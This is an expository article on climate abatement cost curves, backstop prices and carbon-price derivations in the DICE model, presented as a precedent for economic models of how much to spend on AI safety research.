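# Climate abatement cost curves and backstop technologies as a precedent for modelling AI safety spending

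## The question both fields face and the terms they use

An abatement cost curve shows the cost of cutting pollution by each possible amount, from none to all. In climate economics, the pollution is carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, and abatement means cutting emissions below the level they would reach without any policy. In several climate models, the curve ends at a backstop price, the cost of removing the last ton of emissions. This is the price of a backstop technology, which can replace every polluting source, usually at high cost.

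Economists who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence need a similar equation. These catastrophes include an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems and the use of AI to design a weapon such as an engineered virus. Safety research may make them less likely. It covers how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, how to understand what happens inside them, and how to test them. A safety production function is an equation for how much safety spending or research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

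Economists in both fields study how much consumption society should give up now to reduce future harm. To answer this, they have to assume how much harm each unit of spending removes. Climate economists have included that assumption in their models for more than thirty years, while economists working on AI risk started recently and have far less to base it on.

### Marginal cost, convexity and when to stop

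Suppose a factory emits five tons of soot a year, and each ton does 50 dollars of damage to the town around it. Removing the first ton costs 10 dollars. Each further ton costs twice as much as the one before, because the easy fixes run out.

| Tons removed | Cost of the last ton (dollars) | Total cost | Damage avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
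| 3 | 40 | 70 | 150 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 160 | 310 | 250 | −60 |

The marginal cost is the cost of removing one more ton. Here it rises from 10 dollars to 160, and economists call a cost convex when each additional unit costs more than the last. The marginal benefit is the damage prevented by removing that ton, which is always 50 dollars. The town does best by removing three tons, because the third costs 40 dollars and prevents 50 dollars of damage, while the fourth would cost 80 dollars and prevent the same 50. The usual rule is therefore to spend until the marginal cost rises to equal the marginal benefit.

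Comparing total cost with total damage prevented would mislead the town. Removing four tons costs 150 dollars and prevents 200 dollars of damage, so the programme pays for itself, but the town would be 30 dollars better off removing only three.

The best policy can also be to remove none of the soot or all of it. If a ton did only 5 dollars of damage, even the first ton would not be worth removing. If it did 200 dollars of damage, the town should remove all five tons, because the most expensive one costs 160 dollars to remove, which is the backstop price in this example. The best policy depends on the shape of the curve as well as the total cost. Suppose a complete clean-up still costs 310 dollars, but each ton costs 62 dollars. If a ton does 50 dollars of damage, the town should now remove none instead of three.

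### Integrated assessment models and DICE

The cost of cutting soot falls in the same year as the damage it would have done, but carbon dioxide does its damage over decades and centuries, so economists need a model that follows both the economy and the climate through time. Such models are called integrated assessment models, which *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) defines as approaches that combine knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992 and has revised several times. It starts from a standard model of economic growth, in which society invests in capital and so consumes less today to consume more later. DICE treats cutting emissions as another such investment. A computer then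 searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest total well-being over time, with less weight on later generations. The abatement cost curve is one short equation of the twenty or so in the model.

*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, already applies the term "integrated assessment model" to AI. Its model of AI automation combines an account of how computing power drives AI development with a model of economic growth.

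### Where the backstop came from

The idea of a backstop is older than DICE and began as a response to the worry that the world would run out of fuel, rather than to climate change. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, Nordhaus (1973) asked how quickly the world should use up its oil, gas and coal, and what those fuels should cost in the meantime. His model covered the non-Communist world for two hundred years and computed the mix of fuels that would meet fixed energy demands at the lowest discounted cost.

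A fifty-year plan of this sort is no use if it leaves nothing for the fifty-first year. Nordhaus therefore included a backstop technology, which he defined as a set of processes that could meet the demand and had a virtually infinite resource base. It might be extremely expensive, but if it existed, the planning problem had a solution. If an essential fuel was finite and no backstop existed, the plan ended at what he called "the time of extinction". Once the economy ran entirely on the backstop, prices stayed constant and he could leave later years out of the computation.

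The backstop also influenced prices long before anyone used it. Nordhaus showed how with two ways of making electricity. One burns oil, which is free to extract but limited to R units. The other uses nuclear fuel, which is free and superabundant, but needs K dollars of equipment for each unit of output. If people use D units a year, the oil lasts T = R/D years. At that date a unit of electricity costs (r + δ)K, where r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which the equipment wears out. Before then, an owner of oil can sell it and earn interest on the money or leave it in the ground and wait for a better price. Some owners will sell while others hold only if the price of oil rises at the rate of interest. Working backwards from the switch gives the price at any earlier time t:

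p(t) = (r + δ)K × e^(−r(T − t))

At the 10 percent interest rate Nordhaus used, oil today is worth about a tenth of the backstop price if the switch to the backstop is 23 years away. If the stock of oil doubles, the switch moves to 46 years away and oil's value today falls to about a hundredth of the backstop price.

In the full model, the backstop was the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, together with hydrogen made from its electricity. The transition to it was complete by 2120. When Nordhaus made every technology that was still speculative or in development a hundred times more expensive, the price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10 percent. When he did the same to technologies then at the pilot stage, including breeder reactors and shale oil, the price of gasoline rose to 231 percent of its original level. Current prices were thus much less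 sensitive to errors about remote technologies than to errors about the ones next in line, partly because of discounting.

In DICE, by contrast, the backstop replaces fossil fuels because they pollute, whether or not they are running out. Its price is the cost of eliminating the last emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus do not specify the technology, which could be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power, or something not yet discovered. A modeller can therefore include a backstop without knowing what it will be, provided there is some basis for its price.

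### Hazard rates

Climate economists measure abatement in tons of emissions. AI safety spending aims to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, which is convenient to express as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses monthly hazard rates to model a loss of human control over AI.

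To turn a hazard rate into a probability, add up the hazard over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The result is a little below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in the last month counts only if the world has come through the previous eleven. The figure of 0.01 has some currency in policy debate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, and its example is 1 percent a month. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster.)

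Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are low but diverge as they rise, which affects how much safety spending appears to reduce risk. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 cuts the probability of catastrophe from about 11 percent to about 6 percent. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the probability only to 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Someone comparing two models should check whether spending lowers the hazard or the probability, since "cuts the risk in half" can mean either.

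### Why the equation matters for AI

Some economic work on AI risk deals only with the benefits of reducing it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated how much consumption society would be willing to give up to avoid extinction. They found that, even with fairly low aversion to risk, society would give up roughly 70 percent or more of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This figure is a willingness to pay, so it measures how much safety is worth but not whether anyone can supply it at that price.

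A spending recommendation has to account for benefits as well as costs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same rule as the town with the soot, and the best level of spending depends heavily on the values chosen. It is 29.5 percent of GDP in a case that gives some weight to future generations, and zero in about a third of the baseline simulations, which draw the values at random. The zeros come from cases in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones had no measurement of how well spending works, so he assumed a wide range of values. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that he could not give the exact right number.

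Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if risky technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. Faster technological development can then lower the total risk, because it brings protective technology sooner and because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. How much it lowers the risk depends on how effective safety efforts are.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan notes. This gap affects budgets and also several proposals to slow AI development so that safety research has more time. A short delay provides a lot of protection if the research is productive, but if it is weak, reaching the same level of safety could take years, and a rival developer might overtake whoever waited.

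### What a modeller has to choose

Modellers also have to choose a shape for the cost curve. In the soot example, the cheapest reductions came first, and safety research may work the same way, with obvious precautions early and hard problems later. But it may instead need a large team and expensive computing before it produces anything useful. The first dollars would then achieve less than later ones, and setting marginal cost equal to marginal benefit can lead to a poor level of spending, because a small programme looks worthless even though a large one would be worth having.

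The AI cost curve also needs an end point. It might reach zero risk at some finite price, as a climate curve with a backstop reaches zero emissions, or part of the risk might remain however much anyone spends. Jones allows for this with a mitigable share, φ, the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. The choice of end point matters most for very large budgets, because when φ is low, there is soon little removable risk left.

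In DICE, the backstop gets cheaper over time regardless of policy. If costs instead fall because people learn by doing the work, spending today also makes safety cheaper later, a benefit that a comparison of this year's costs and benefits would miss. For AI, costs could also rise over time, because more capable systems may be harder to make safe, even if they help with the research.

Barrage and Nordhaus drew their cost curve from detailed models of the processes that would replace fossil fuels. No such models exist for AI catastrophe, so modellers have to use expert judgment, indirect evidence from existing safety work, or a value chosen to make the model match a forecast. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, relies on forecasters' judgments and describes the resulting figures as a conditional scenario, not as estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

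## How DICE writes the cost of cutting emissions

DICE-2023 has one equation for the cost of cutting emissions:

Λ(t) = θ1(t) × μ(t)^θ2

Here Λ is the cost in year t as a share of the world's output, and μ is the control rate, the fraction of emissions that policy removes. When policy removes all emissions, μ is 1 and Λ equals θ1, so θ1 is the share of output needed to eliminate emissions. The exponent θ2 determines how steeply the cost rises as μ increases. Barrage and Nordhaus set θ2 at 2.6, so removing half of all emissions costs about a sixth as much as removing all of them (0.5^2.6 is about 0.165).

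Economists call this a reduced-form equation. It describes the combined cost of many changes to power stations, vehicles, factories and farms without representing any of them.

### From a share of output to a price per ton

Carbon taxes and technology cost estimates are in dollars per ton, so comparing the equation with them requires converting it to the same units. Let Y be output in dollars and σ the emissions per dollar of output without policy. Uncontrolled emissions are then σY. A control rate of μ cuts emissions by μσY tons and costs θ1 × μ^θ2 × Y dollars.

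Now raise μ slightly. The cost rises at a rate of θ1 × θ2 × μ^(θ2 − 1) × Y, which is the derivative of the cost with respect to μ. The tons removed rise at a rate of σY. Dividing the first by the second gives the marginal cost of a ton:

MC = (θ1 × θ2 / σ) × μ^(θ2 − 1)

Output cancels out, so the marginal cost does not depend on the size of the economy. The backstop price p is the marginal cost of the last ton, where μ = 1. Setting MC equal to p at that point gives θ1 × θ2 / σ = p, and therefore

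θ1 = p × σ / θ2

Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, derives the same condition and stresses that θ1 is not a free parameter. The modeller picks a backstop price and an exponent, takes emissions per dollar from data, and θ1 follows. Putting it back into the marginal cost leaves a simpler formula:

MC = p × μ^(θ2 − 1)

The average cost per ton is the marginal cost divided by the exponent θ2. When θ2 is 2.6, the average ton removed always costs 38 percent as much as the last one.

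Some versions of DICE give prices per ton of carbon and others per ton of carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon makes 44/12, or about 3.67, tons of carbon dioxide, so a price per ton of carbon is about 3.67 times the equivalent price per ton of carbon dioxide.

### The numbers for 2020

The backstop price for 2050 in DICE-2023 is 515 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, in 2019 dollars. The price falls by 1 percent a year until 2050, so the 2020 price is about 515 × 1.01^30, or 694 dollars.

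Industrial emissions of carbon dioxide in 2020 were 0.291 kilograms per dollar of output. DICE-2023 also counts emissions from land use and gases such as methane, which bring the total that policy can cut to 140 percent of the industrial figure, or 0.407 kilograms. At 694 dollars a ton, a kilogram costs 0.694 dollars, so

θ1 = 0.694 × 0.407 / 2.6 = 0.109

Eliminating emissions in 2020 would thus have cost about 11 percent of world output, the figure Barrage and Nordhaus give. Eliminating only industrial carbon dioxide, which is all that policy could cut in earlier versions of DICE, would have cost 7.8 percent at the same prices.

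| Emissions removed in 2020 | Marginal cost (dollars per ton) | Average cost (dollars per ton) | Total cost (share of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 2 | 0.005% |
| 25% | 76 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 229 | 88 | 1.8% |
| 75% | 438 | 168 | 5.2% |
| 90% | 586 | 226 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 694 | 267 | 10.9% |

Cutting the last tenth of emissions accounts for about a quarter of the cost of cutting them all. The first row matches Barrage and Nordhaus's description of 2020, in which policies cut emissions by about 5 percent and were equivalent to an average carbon price of about 6 dollars.

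The 2023 working paper gives the exponent as 2.6, and the results in the 2024 journal version fit it. Three policies in the journal version cut emissions by 27, 39 and 55 percent in 2050, at carbon prices of 63, 115 and 200 dollars. The formula gives 63, 114 and 198 dollars, and rounding in the control rates can explain the differences.

The cost of eliminating emissions falls to 2.7 percent of output by 2100, partly because the backstop technology gets cheaper. Its price declines by just 0.1 percent a year after 2050, to about 490 dollars in 2100. If only that price changed, eliminating emissions in 2100 would still cost 7.7 percent of output. The rest of the decline comes from the fall in σ. Each dollar of output produces fewer emissions even without climate policy, so there is less to remove.

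### What the formula builds in

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the marginal cost of abatement falls to zero as μ does. In 2020, the marginal cost at a 1 percent cut is 44 cents a ton. Some abatement is therefore worthwhile whenever emissions do any harm. In the soot example, it was best to remove nothing when a ton did little damage. DICE cannot produce that result because its cost curve is a power function, which is a modelling choice rather than a finding about energy.

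Other modellers have allowed for a minimum price. In *A Reduced-Complexity Model of Process-Based IAMs*, Bednar and Baklanov (2025) fitted simple cost functions to the results of much larger energy models. Their marginal cost curves start from a floor, which the fitting can set above zero. When it does, a carbon price below the floor pays for none of the abatement that the curve covers.

In DICE, eliminating emissions completely has a finite cost. The power function also continues past μ = 1, and DICE-2023 allows a control rate of up to 110 percent after 2120. A rate above 100 percent means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than the economy emits. At 110 percent, the marginal cost is 16 percent above the backstop price. A modeller who thought the last few percent of emissions were impossible to eliminate would need a different function, in which the cost grows without limit as μ approaches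 1.

The curve also gives the cost of cutting emissions efficiently. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that every country takes part and faces the same carbon price, so the cheapest reductions come first, wherever they are. They call this assumption highly optimistic. If some countries stay out, the others have to make more expensive cuts to reach the same total, and the real cost is higher than the curve shows.

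In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions falls with time alone. Economists call such a change exogenous because it comes from outside the model. *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model* (Fiddaman, 1995) listed emissions-reduction technology among the key variables that the original DICE took as exogenous. Barrage and Nordhaus list this assumption as an open issue and say the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulations is overwhelming. They kept the assumption because economists understand that response poorly and because including it makes the model harder to solve.

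In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions today doesn't depend on past cuts. A world that removed 40 percent of its emissions last year pays the same to remove 50 percent this year as a world that removed none. Past cuts do affect which cuts are possible, because DICE-2023 lets the control rate rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years.

Bednar and Baklanov did give their curves a memory. In simplified form, their marginal cost is

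P(t) = a × (A(t) − l × A(t − 1))^b + d

where A is the amount of abatement, d is the floor price, a and b set the steepness, and l is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the last period's abatement carries over. Suppose l is 0.9 and the world removed 10 billion tons in the last period. The first 9 billion tons now cost only the floor price each, and the rising part of the curve starts after that. If l and d are both 0, the memory and the floor disappear and the equation becomes a power function like the one in DICE.

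### Why a higher exponent makes a complete cut cheaper

If the backstop price stays the same, a higher exponent lowers the cost of eliminating emissions, because θ2 is in the denominator of θ1 = p × σ / θ2. A higher exponent also makes the cost more convex, which can make it sound like a more pessimistic assumption. The results below use the 2020 values for price and emissions.

| Exponent θ2 | Marginal cost at a 50% cut (dollars per ton) | Cost of a 50% cut (share of output) | Cost of a 100% cut (share of output) |
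|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 694 | 14.1% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 347 | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| 2.6 | 229 | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 87 | 0.4% | 7.1% |

The total cost is the sum of the marginal costs of all the tons, and the last ton costs 694 dollars in every row. With an exponent of 1, every other ton costs 694 dollars too. With a higher exponent, the marginal cost stays low for longer, so every ton before the last costs less.

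This result depends on holding the backstop price fixed. If a modeller instead keeps θ1 at 0.109 and raises the exponent from 2.6 to 4, a complete cut still costs 10.9 percent of output, but the price of the last ton rises from 694 to about 1,070 dollars. Partial cuts become cheaper in both cases, though by different amounts. Anyone who tests the effect of the exponent should therefore state whether they hold the backstop price or θ1 fixed.

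### How the values changed between versions

The form of the equation has stayed the same since 1992, while the numbers in it have changed several times.

| Version | Exponent θ2 | Backstop price per ton of carbon dioxide | Assumed decline in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-1992 | 2.887 | None (a complete cut costs 6.9% of output) | None |
| DICE-2007 | 2.8 | $319 in 2005 (2005 dollars) | 5% per decade at first |
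| DICE-2013R | 2.8 | $344 in 2010 (2005 dollars) | 2.5% every five years |
| DICE-2016R | 2.6 | $550 in 2015 (2010 dollars) | 2.5% every five years |
| DICE-2023 | 2.6 | $694 in 2020, $515 in 2050 (2019 dollars) | 1% a year to 2050, then 0.1% |

In DICE-1992 Nordhaus chose θ1 directly and kept it constant. Emissions per dollar of output (σ) fell over time, so the implied price of cutting the last ton, θ1 × θ2 / σ, rose. Later versions start from a backstop price that falls over time and calculate θ1 from it. The 2007 code has a backstop price of 1,170 dollars per ton of carbon (319 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide).

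The DICE-2016R values are in the model code on the website of GAMS, the company whose software Nordhaus used to write DICE. The new exponent and price both made abatement more expensive. Lowering the exponent from 2.8 to 2.6 at an unchanged backstop price raises the marginal cost of a 50 percent cut in emissions by about 15 percent.

The backstop prices in DICE-2016 and DICE-2023 can't be compared directly because they refer to different years and are in different dollars. If the 2016 price falls by 2.5 percent every five years, it reaches 461 in 2010 dollars by 2050. American prices rose by about 17 percent between 2010 and 2019, so that is roughly 540 in 2019 dollars, slightly more than the 515 in DICE-2023. DICE-2023 has a higher price in 2020 mainly because it assumes a faster decline between 2020 and 2050.

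### Where the 2023 price came from

Barrage and Nordhaus inferred the 515 dollars from the ENGAGE study, in which several research teams ran their own detailed energy models on a common set of scenarios. These models represent particular ways of producing and using energy, and they calculate the carbon price needed to bring emissions down to a given level. Bednar and Baklanov, who worked from the same study, needed ten cost functions to approximate each model, whereas DICE has a single curve. Three of the ten cover replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, biomass or other renewables, and one covers using less energy. Two cover industrial processes and land use, and four cover capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, biomass, industry or the open air.

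Barrage and Nordhaus based the backstop price on the marginal cost of reaching zero net emissions in the scenarios that get there. The median estimate was 515 dollars in 2050. They used that year because it is the earliest in which most of the models can reach net zero. The 2020 price has a weaker basis, because it comes from extending the assumed decline back thirty years, to a date by which most of the models could not have cut emissions completely. The figure of 11 percent of output has the same weakness.

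The ENGAGE median sets only the marginal cost of eliminating all emissions. Most policies in the model make smaller cuts, whose cost also depends on the exponent, which kept its 2016 value of 2.6. With a backstop price of 515 dollars, the formula gives a marginal cost of 114 dollars for a 39 percent cut in 2050. An exponent of 2 would raise that to 201 dollars, and an exponent of 3 would lower it to 78.

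Barrage and Nordhaus call estimates of the backstop price controversial and acknowledge that theirs is high compared with some estimates for renewables or carbon capture. The backstop price applies to the last ton of emissions cut, which may come from a source that solar panels cannot replace, so cheap solar electricity would not by itself prove their estimate wrong. Cattle, for example, emit methane when they digest grass. DICE-2023 applies the same control rate to methane as to carbon dioxide from power stations, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn in their 2023 working paper that the model may overestimate how much abatement is realistic if such sources are harder to control.

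## From the cost curve to the optimal carbon policy

Suppose governments charge P dollars for every ton of carbon dioxide. A company then saves money by cutting each ton that costs less than P to remove, and it pays the charge on the rest. Across the economy, emissions fall until the marginal cost of abatement equals P. In DICE the marginal cost is p × μ^(θ2 − 1), where p is the backstop price. Setting this equal to P and solving for μ turns a price into a quantity:

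μ = (P / p)^(1/(θ2 − 1))

The share of emissions removed depends only on the ratio of the carbon price to the backstop price. With the exponent θ2 at 2.6, the share equals this ratio raised to the power 1/1.6, or 0.625. A carbon price at a tenth of the backstop price removes 24 percent of emissions, and a price at half of it removes 65 percent.

The calculation also works in reverse. Early versions of DICE searched for the best control rate and derived the carbon price from it, while recent ones can search for the price directly. Barrage and Nordhaus note that both methods give the same solution if the model contains no uncertainty.

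Their 2023 working paper lists prices and control rates separately, so a reader can use them to test the formula. Besides the optimal policy, it includes a scenario that adds a 2 °C warming limit and one that extends countries' Paris Agreement pledges. The backstop price is about 569 dollars in 2040 and 510 dollars in 2060.

| Policy | Year | Carbon price (dollars per ton) | Control rate from the formula | Published control rate |
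|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2040 | 90 | 32% | 32% |
| Optimal | 2060 | 148 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 °C limit | 2040 | 155 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 °C limit | 2060 | 306 | 73% | 73% |
| Paris pledges | 2040 | 47 | 21% | 21% |
| Paris pledges | 2060 | 70 | 29% | 29% |

### Changing one assumption at a time

Holding the 2040 price at 90 dollars and changing one part of the cost curve shows how much the quantity depends on that part.

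| Change to the cost curve | Control rate in 2040 at 90 dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Exponent of 2 | 16% |
| Exponent of 3 | 40% |
| Half the backstop price | 49% |
| Twice the backstop price | 20% |

A carbon price of 90 dollars is 16 percent of the backstop price. With an exponent of 2, marginal cost rises in a straight line, so this price cuts emissions by 16 percent. The same price cuts them by 40 percent with an exponent of 3, because marginal cost stays low for longer. The range narrows to between 21 and 37 percent if a modeller holds θ1 fixed instead of the backstop price.

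Grubb, Wieners and Yang (2021) observe in *Modeling myths* that much of the economic debate about climate policy has been over damages and the price of carbon. The exponent of the abatement cost curve can matter as much for the quantity of abatement. In the working paper, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 percent raises the 2040 control rate from 24 to 39 percent. Raising the exponent from 2 to 3 at a constant price has a larger effect. There is little evidence for an exponent of 2.6.

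*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) treats the exponent, the initial backstop price and its rate of decline as uncertain, and draws each uniformly from a range. It uses the DICE-2016 curve, partly because its authors had no such ranges for the DICE-2023 curve.

Choosing a somewhat wrong control rate may cost little, however. In the 2024 journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the optimal policy, which removes 39 percent of emissions in 2050, is worth 120 trillion dollars in today's terms compared with current policies. The 2 °C policy removes 55 percent and is still worth 107 trillion dollars, while the Paris policy removes 27 percent and is worth 85 trillion. In the soot example too, marginal cost is close to marginal benefit near the best quantity, so a few tons more or less change the total net benefit very little. The three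 climate policy estimates use the same cost curve and the same damages, so they do not measure the loss from getting those wrong.

### Where the carbon price comes from

The optimal carbon price should equal the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted monetary value of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, because avoiding this harm is the marginal benefit of abatement. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) adds the condition that the control rate must not be at its upper or lower limit.

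In the journal version of DICE-2023, the optimal carbon price in 2050 is 115 dollars, slightly below the social cost of carbon of 125 dollars. The two probably differ because one control rate covers both carbon dioxide and other gases, while the social cost of carbon includes only the harm from carbon dioxide.

The discount rate greatly affects the social cost of carbon because a ton of carbon dioxide does harm for centuries. A dollar of harm a hundred years from now counts for 37 cents today at a discount rate of 1 percent and for less than 1 cent at 5 percent. In the working paper, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is 429 dollars at 1 percent and 33 dollars at 5 percent.

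The optimal policy also depends on the size of the damages. DICE-2023 assumes that damage grows with the square of warming and reaches 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran a version with damages about three times as high, which raised the 2020 social cost of carbon from 53 to 132 dollars. It rose less than threefold partly because the stricter policy limits warming, and with a quadratic function each further fraction of a degree does less harm in a cooler world.

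Climate policy itself has a smaller effect on the social cost of carbon. The 2020 figure is 61 dollars if current policies continue and 53 dollars under the optimal policy, even though current policies remove only 10 percent of emissions in 2100 and the optimal policy removes 76 percent. A cheaper backstop leads to more abatement, which lowers the social cost of carbon only slightly, so holding the price at 90 dollars while changing the cost curve is a fair approximation. The gap between the two policies does widen with time, and in 2050 the figures are 150 and 127 dollars.

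The carbon price also depends on the climate equations. In *The climate in climate economics*, Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022) fitted the climate part of DICE-2016 to the average and to the extremes of detailed climate models. With quadratic damages, the social cost of carbon varied by a factor of four across these fits. With a cost-curve exponent of 2.6, a fourfold rise in the carbon price multiplies the control rate by 2.4, as long as the rate stays below 100 percent.

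Folini and colleagues also found that the social cost of carbon in DICE-2016 was too sensitive to the discount rate because Nordhaus had calibrated the climate equations badly. Too much carbon dioxide stayed in the model's atmosphere, and temperature responded too slowly. Part of the apparent effect of discounting therefore came from the climate equations. Barrage and Nordhaus have since revised them.

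### Why the optimal policy starts slowly

In DICE-2016, the optimal policy tightens over more than a century. Grubb and colleagues show that emissions dip at first, then rise until 2050 and reach zero only in 2130. Spending on abatement grows gradually and peaks at 0.8 percent of GDP when emissions reach zero.

Emissions can rise while policy gets stricter because the control rate is the share of no-policy emissions that policy removes, and no-policy emissions can grow. This growth also slows the fall in emissions in DICE-2023. The optimal control rate rises from 5 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2050, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions fall only from 43.2 to 40.5 billion tons. Without policy, they would have grown to about 67 billion tons.

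The peak in spending is low because θ1 falls over time, as it does in DICE-2023. By 2130 the backstop price in DICE-2016 has dropped from $550 to about $307, and emissions per dollar of output have fallen too.

Abatement increases over time mainly because the carbon price rises. Damages in DICE are a share of output, so a richer world loses more money from the same warming. Each additional ton emitted also does more harm in a warmer world. Grubb and colleagues argue that abatement also increases because it gets cheaper with time alone, which makes waiting worthwhile.

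In DICE-2023, the optimal control rate rises from 32 percent in 2040 to 46 percent in 2060. If the backstop price had stayed at 569 dollars, the 2060 carbon price would still have removed 43 percent of emissions. The falling backstop price thus accounts for about 3 of the 14 percentage points, and the rising carbon price for the rest. Waiting would have a larger advantage in a model with faster cost declines.

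Discounting favours waiting as well. Suppose a ton costs 100 dollars to remove today and costs fall by 1 percent a year. Removing a similar ton in ten years would cost about 90 dollars, which is worth 61 dollars today at a discount rate of 4 percent. Waiting therefore saves 39 dollars, and would still save 32 if costs did not fall at all. This saving has to be weighed against the harm the ton does during the ten extra years.

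Some policies set a fixed limit on total emissions and ignore when the harm occurs. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (Seshadri, 2018) shows that a carbon tax rising at the rate of interest is the cheapest way to stay within such a limit. The remaining emissions are like a finite stock of oil, whose price also rose at the rate of interest in Nordhaus's 1973 model. When Seshadri added climate damages, the tax started higher and rose more slowly.

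The DICE-2023 prices fit this pattern. From 2040 to 2060, the optimal price rises by 2.5 percent a year. With the 2 °C limit, it rises by 3.5 percent a year, which is closer to the model's average discount rate of 3.9 percent for the century.

Grubb and colleagues reran DICE-2016 with damages five times as high, and then with a damage function that rises much more sharply above 2.5 °C. Abatement was higher in both cases, but it still increased steadily until emissions reached zero. They conclude that this gradual rise comes largely from the structure of the abatement costs.

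That conclusion depends on a carbon price that starts low. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the social cost of carbon in DICE-2023 is 505 dollars in 2025, when the backstop price is about 660 dollars. On the cost curve, the optimal emissions cut at that carbon price would be about 85 percent immediately, up from 5 percent in 2020. One of Grubb and colleagues' main criticisms of such models is that the cost equation makes this change no more expensive over five years than over fifty.

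The slow path also depends on the rest of the model. Nordhaus's analysis favoured letting warming reach 3.5 °C in 2100. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, found that the much stricter targets of the Paris Agreement may be optimal in an updated version of DICE. Their changes include better-calibrated carbon-cycle equations.

### The limit on the speed of abatement

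DICE-2023 rules out very fast cuts with its cap of 12 percentage points on the rise in the control rate every five years. The effect of the cap is visible in the working paper's results:

| Scenario | Control rate in 2030 | Control rate in 2040 | Carbon price in 2040 (dollars) | Carbon price in 2060 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% discount rate | 19% | 24% | 58 | 92 |
| Optimal | 24% | 32% | 90 | 148 |
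| 3% discount rate | 24% | 39% | 128 | 184 |
| 2 °C limit | 24% | 44% | 155 | 306 |
| 2% discount rate | 24% | 48% | 176 | 288 |
| Tripled damages | 24% | 48% | 176 | 330 |
| 1% discount rate | 24% | 48% | 176 | 431 |

Six of the seven scenarios have the same control rate in 2030, although their social cost of carbon in 2025 ranges from 62 to 505 dollars. DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, from a version of the model in the programming language Julia, gives control rates to several decimal places, and all six are exactly 24.0 percent, so the match is not due to rounding. The seventh scenario, with a discount rate of 4 percent, rounds to 24 percent but is 23.7, just below the cap.

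The cap makes little difference to the optimal policy. Interpolating between the social cost of carbon in 2025 and in 2050 gives about 71 dollars in 2030, and at that price the curve implies a cut of roughly 26 percent without the cap. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same method gives 215 dollars and a cut of about 51 percent, more than twice what the cap allows.

Tripling the damages gives the same 2040 carbon price as lowering the discount rate to 2 percent or 1 percent, because all three scenarios are at the cap of 48 percent. The marginal cost there is 0.48^1.6 × 569, or 176 dollars. The cost curve and the cap determine this price, so it does not measure the effect of damages or discounting.

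Without the cap, the three scenarios would differ. Interpolation puts the social cost of carbon in 2040 at about 228 dollars with tripled damages, 249 dollars at a 2 percent discount rate and 565 dollars at 1 percent. At those values, the cost curve implies emissions cuts of about 56 percent, 60 percent and nearly 100 percent. This method slightly overstates the cuts for the optimal policy and the 3 percent discount rate, where the cap does not apply in 2040. It gives 33 percent for the first and 41 percent for the second, compared with published figures of 32 and 39 percent. By 2060, only the scenario with a 1 percent discount rate is still at a limit, and the carbon prices in the others reflect their assumptions.

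The ceilings in the results are 24 percent in 2030, 48 percent in 2040 and 72 percent in 2050. They rise by 12 percentage points every five years, counting from zero in 2020 rather than from the 5 percent already in place. DICEModel.jl's *The DICEModel Module* lists the upper bounds on the control rate among the parameters, which the program sets before it searches for the best policy. In that version, at least, the ceiling depends only on the date, so a world that did little in the 2030s could still jump to 48 percent in 2040, even though the papers describe the cap as a limit on the rise per period.

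Barrage and Nordhaus took the limits on the control rate from runs in which modellers imposed extremely high carbon prices on detailed energy models. The limits therefore have some basis, though it comes from other models rather than observed transitions. They add no extra cost for fast abatement until the control rate reaches the limit, then rule out any higher rate at any price. Other modellers replace the limits with a cost that grows with the speed of abatement.

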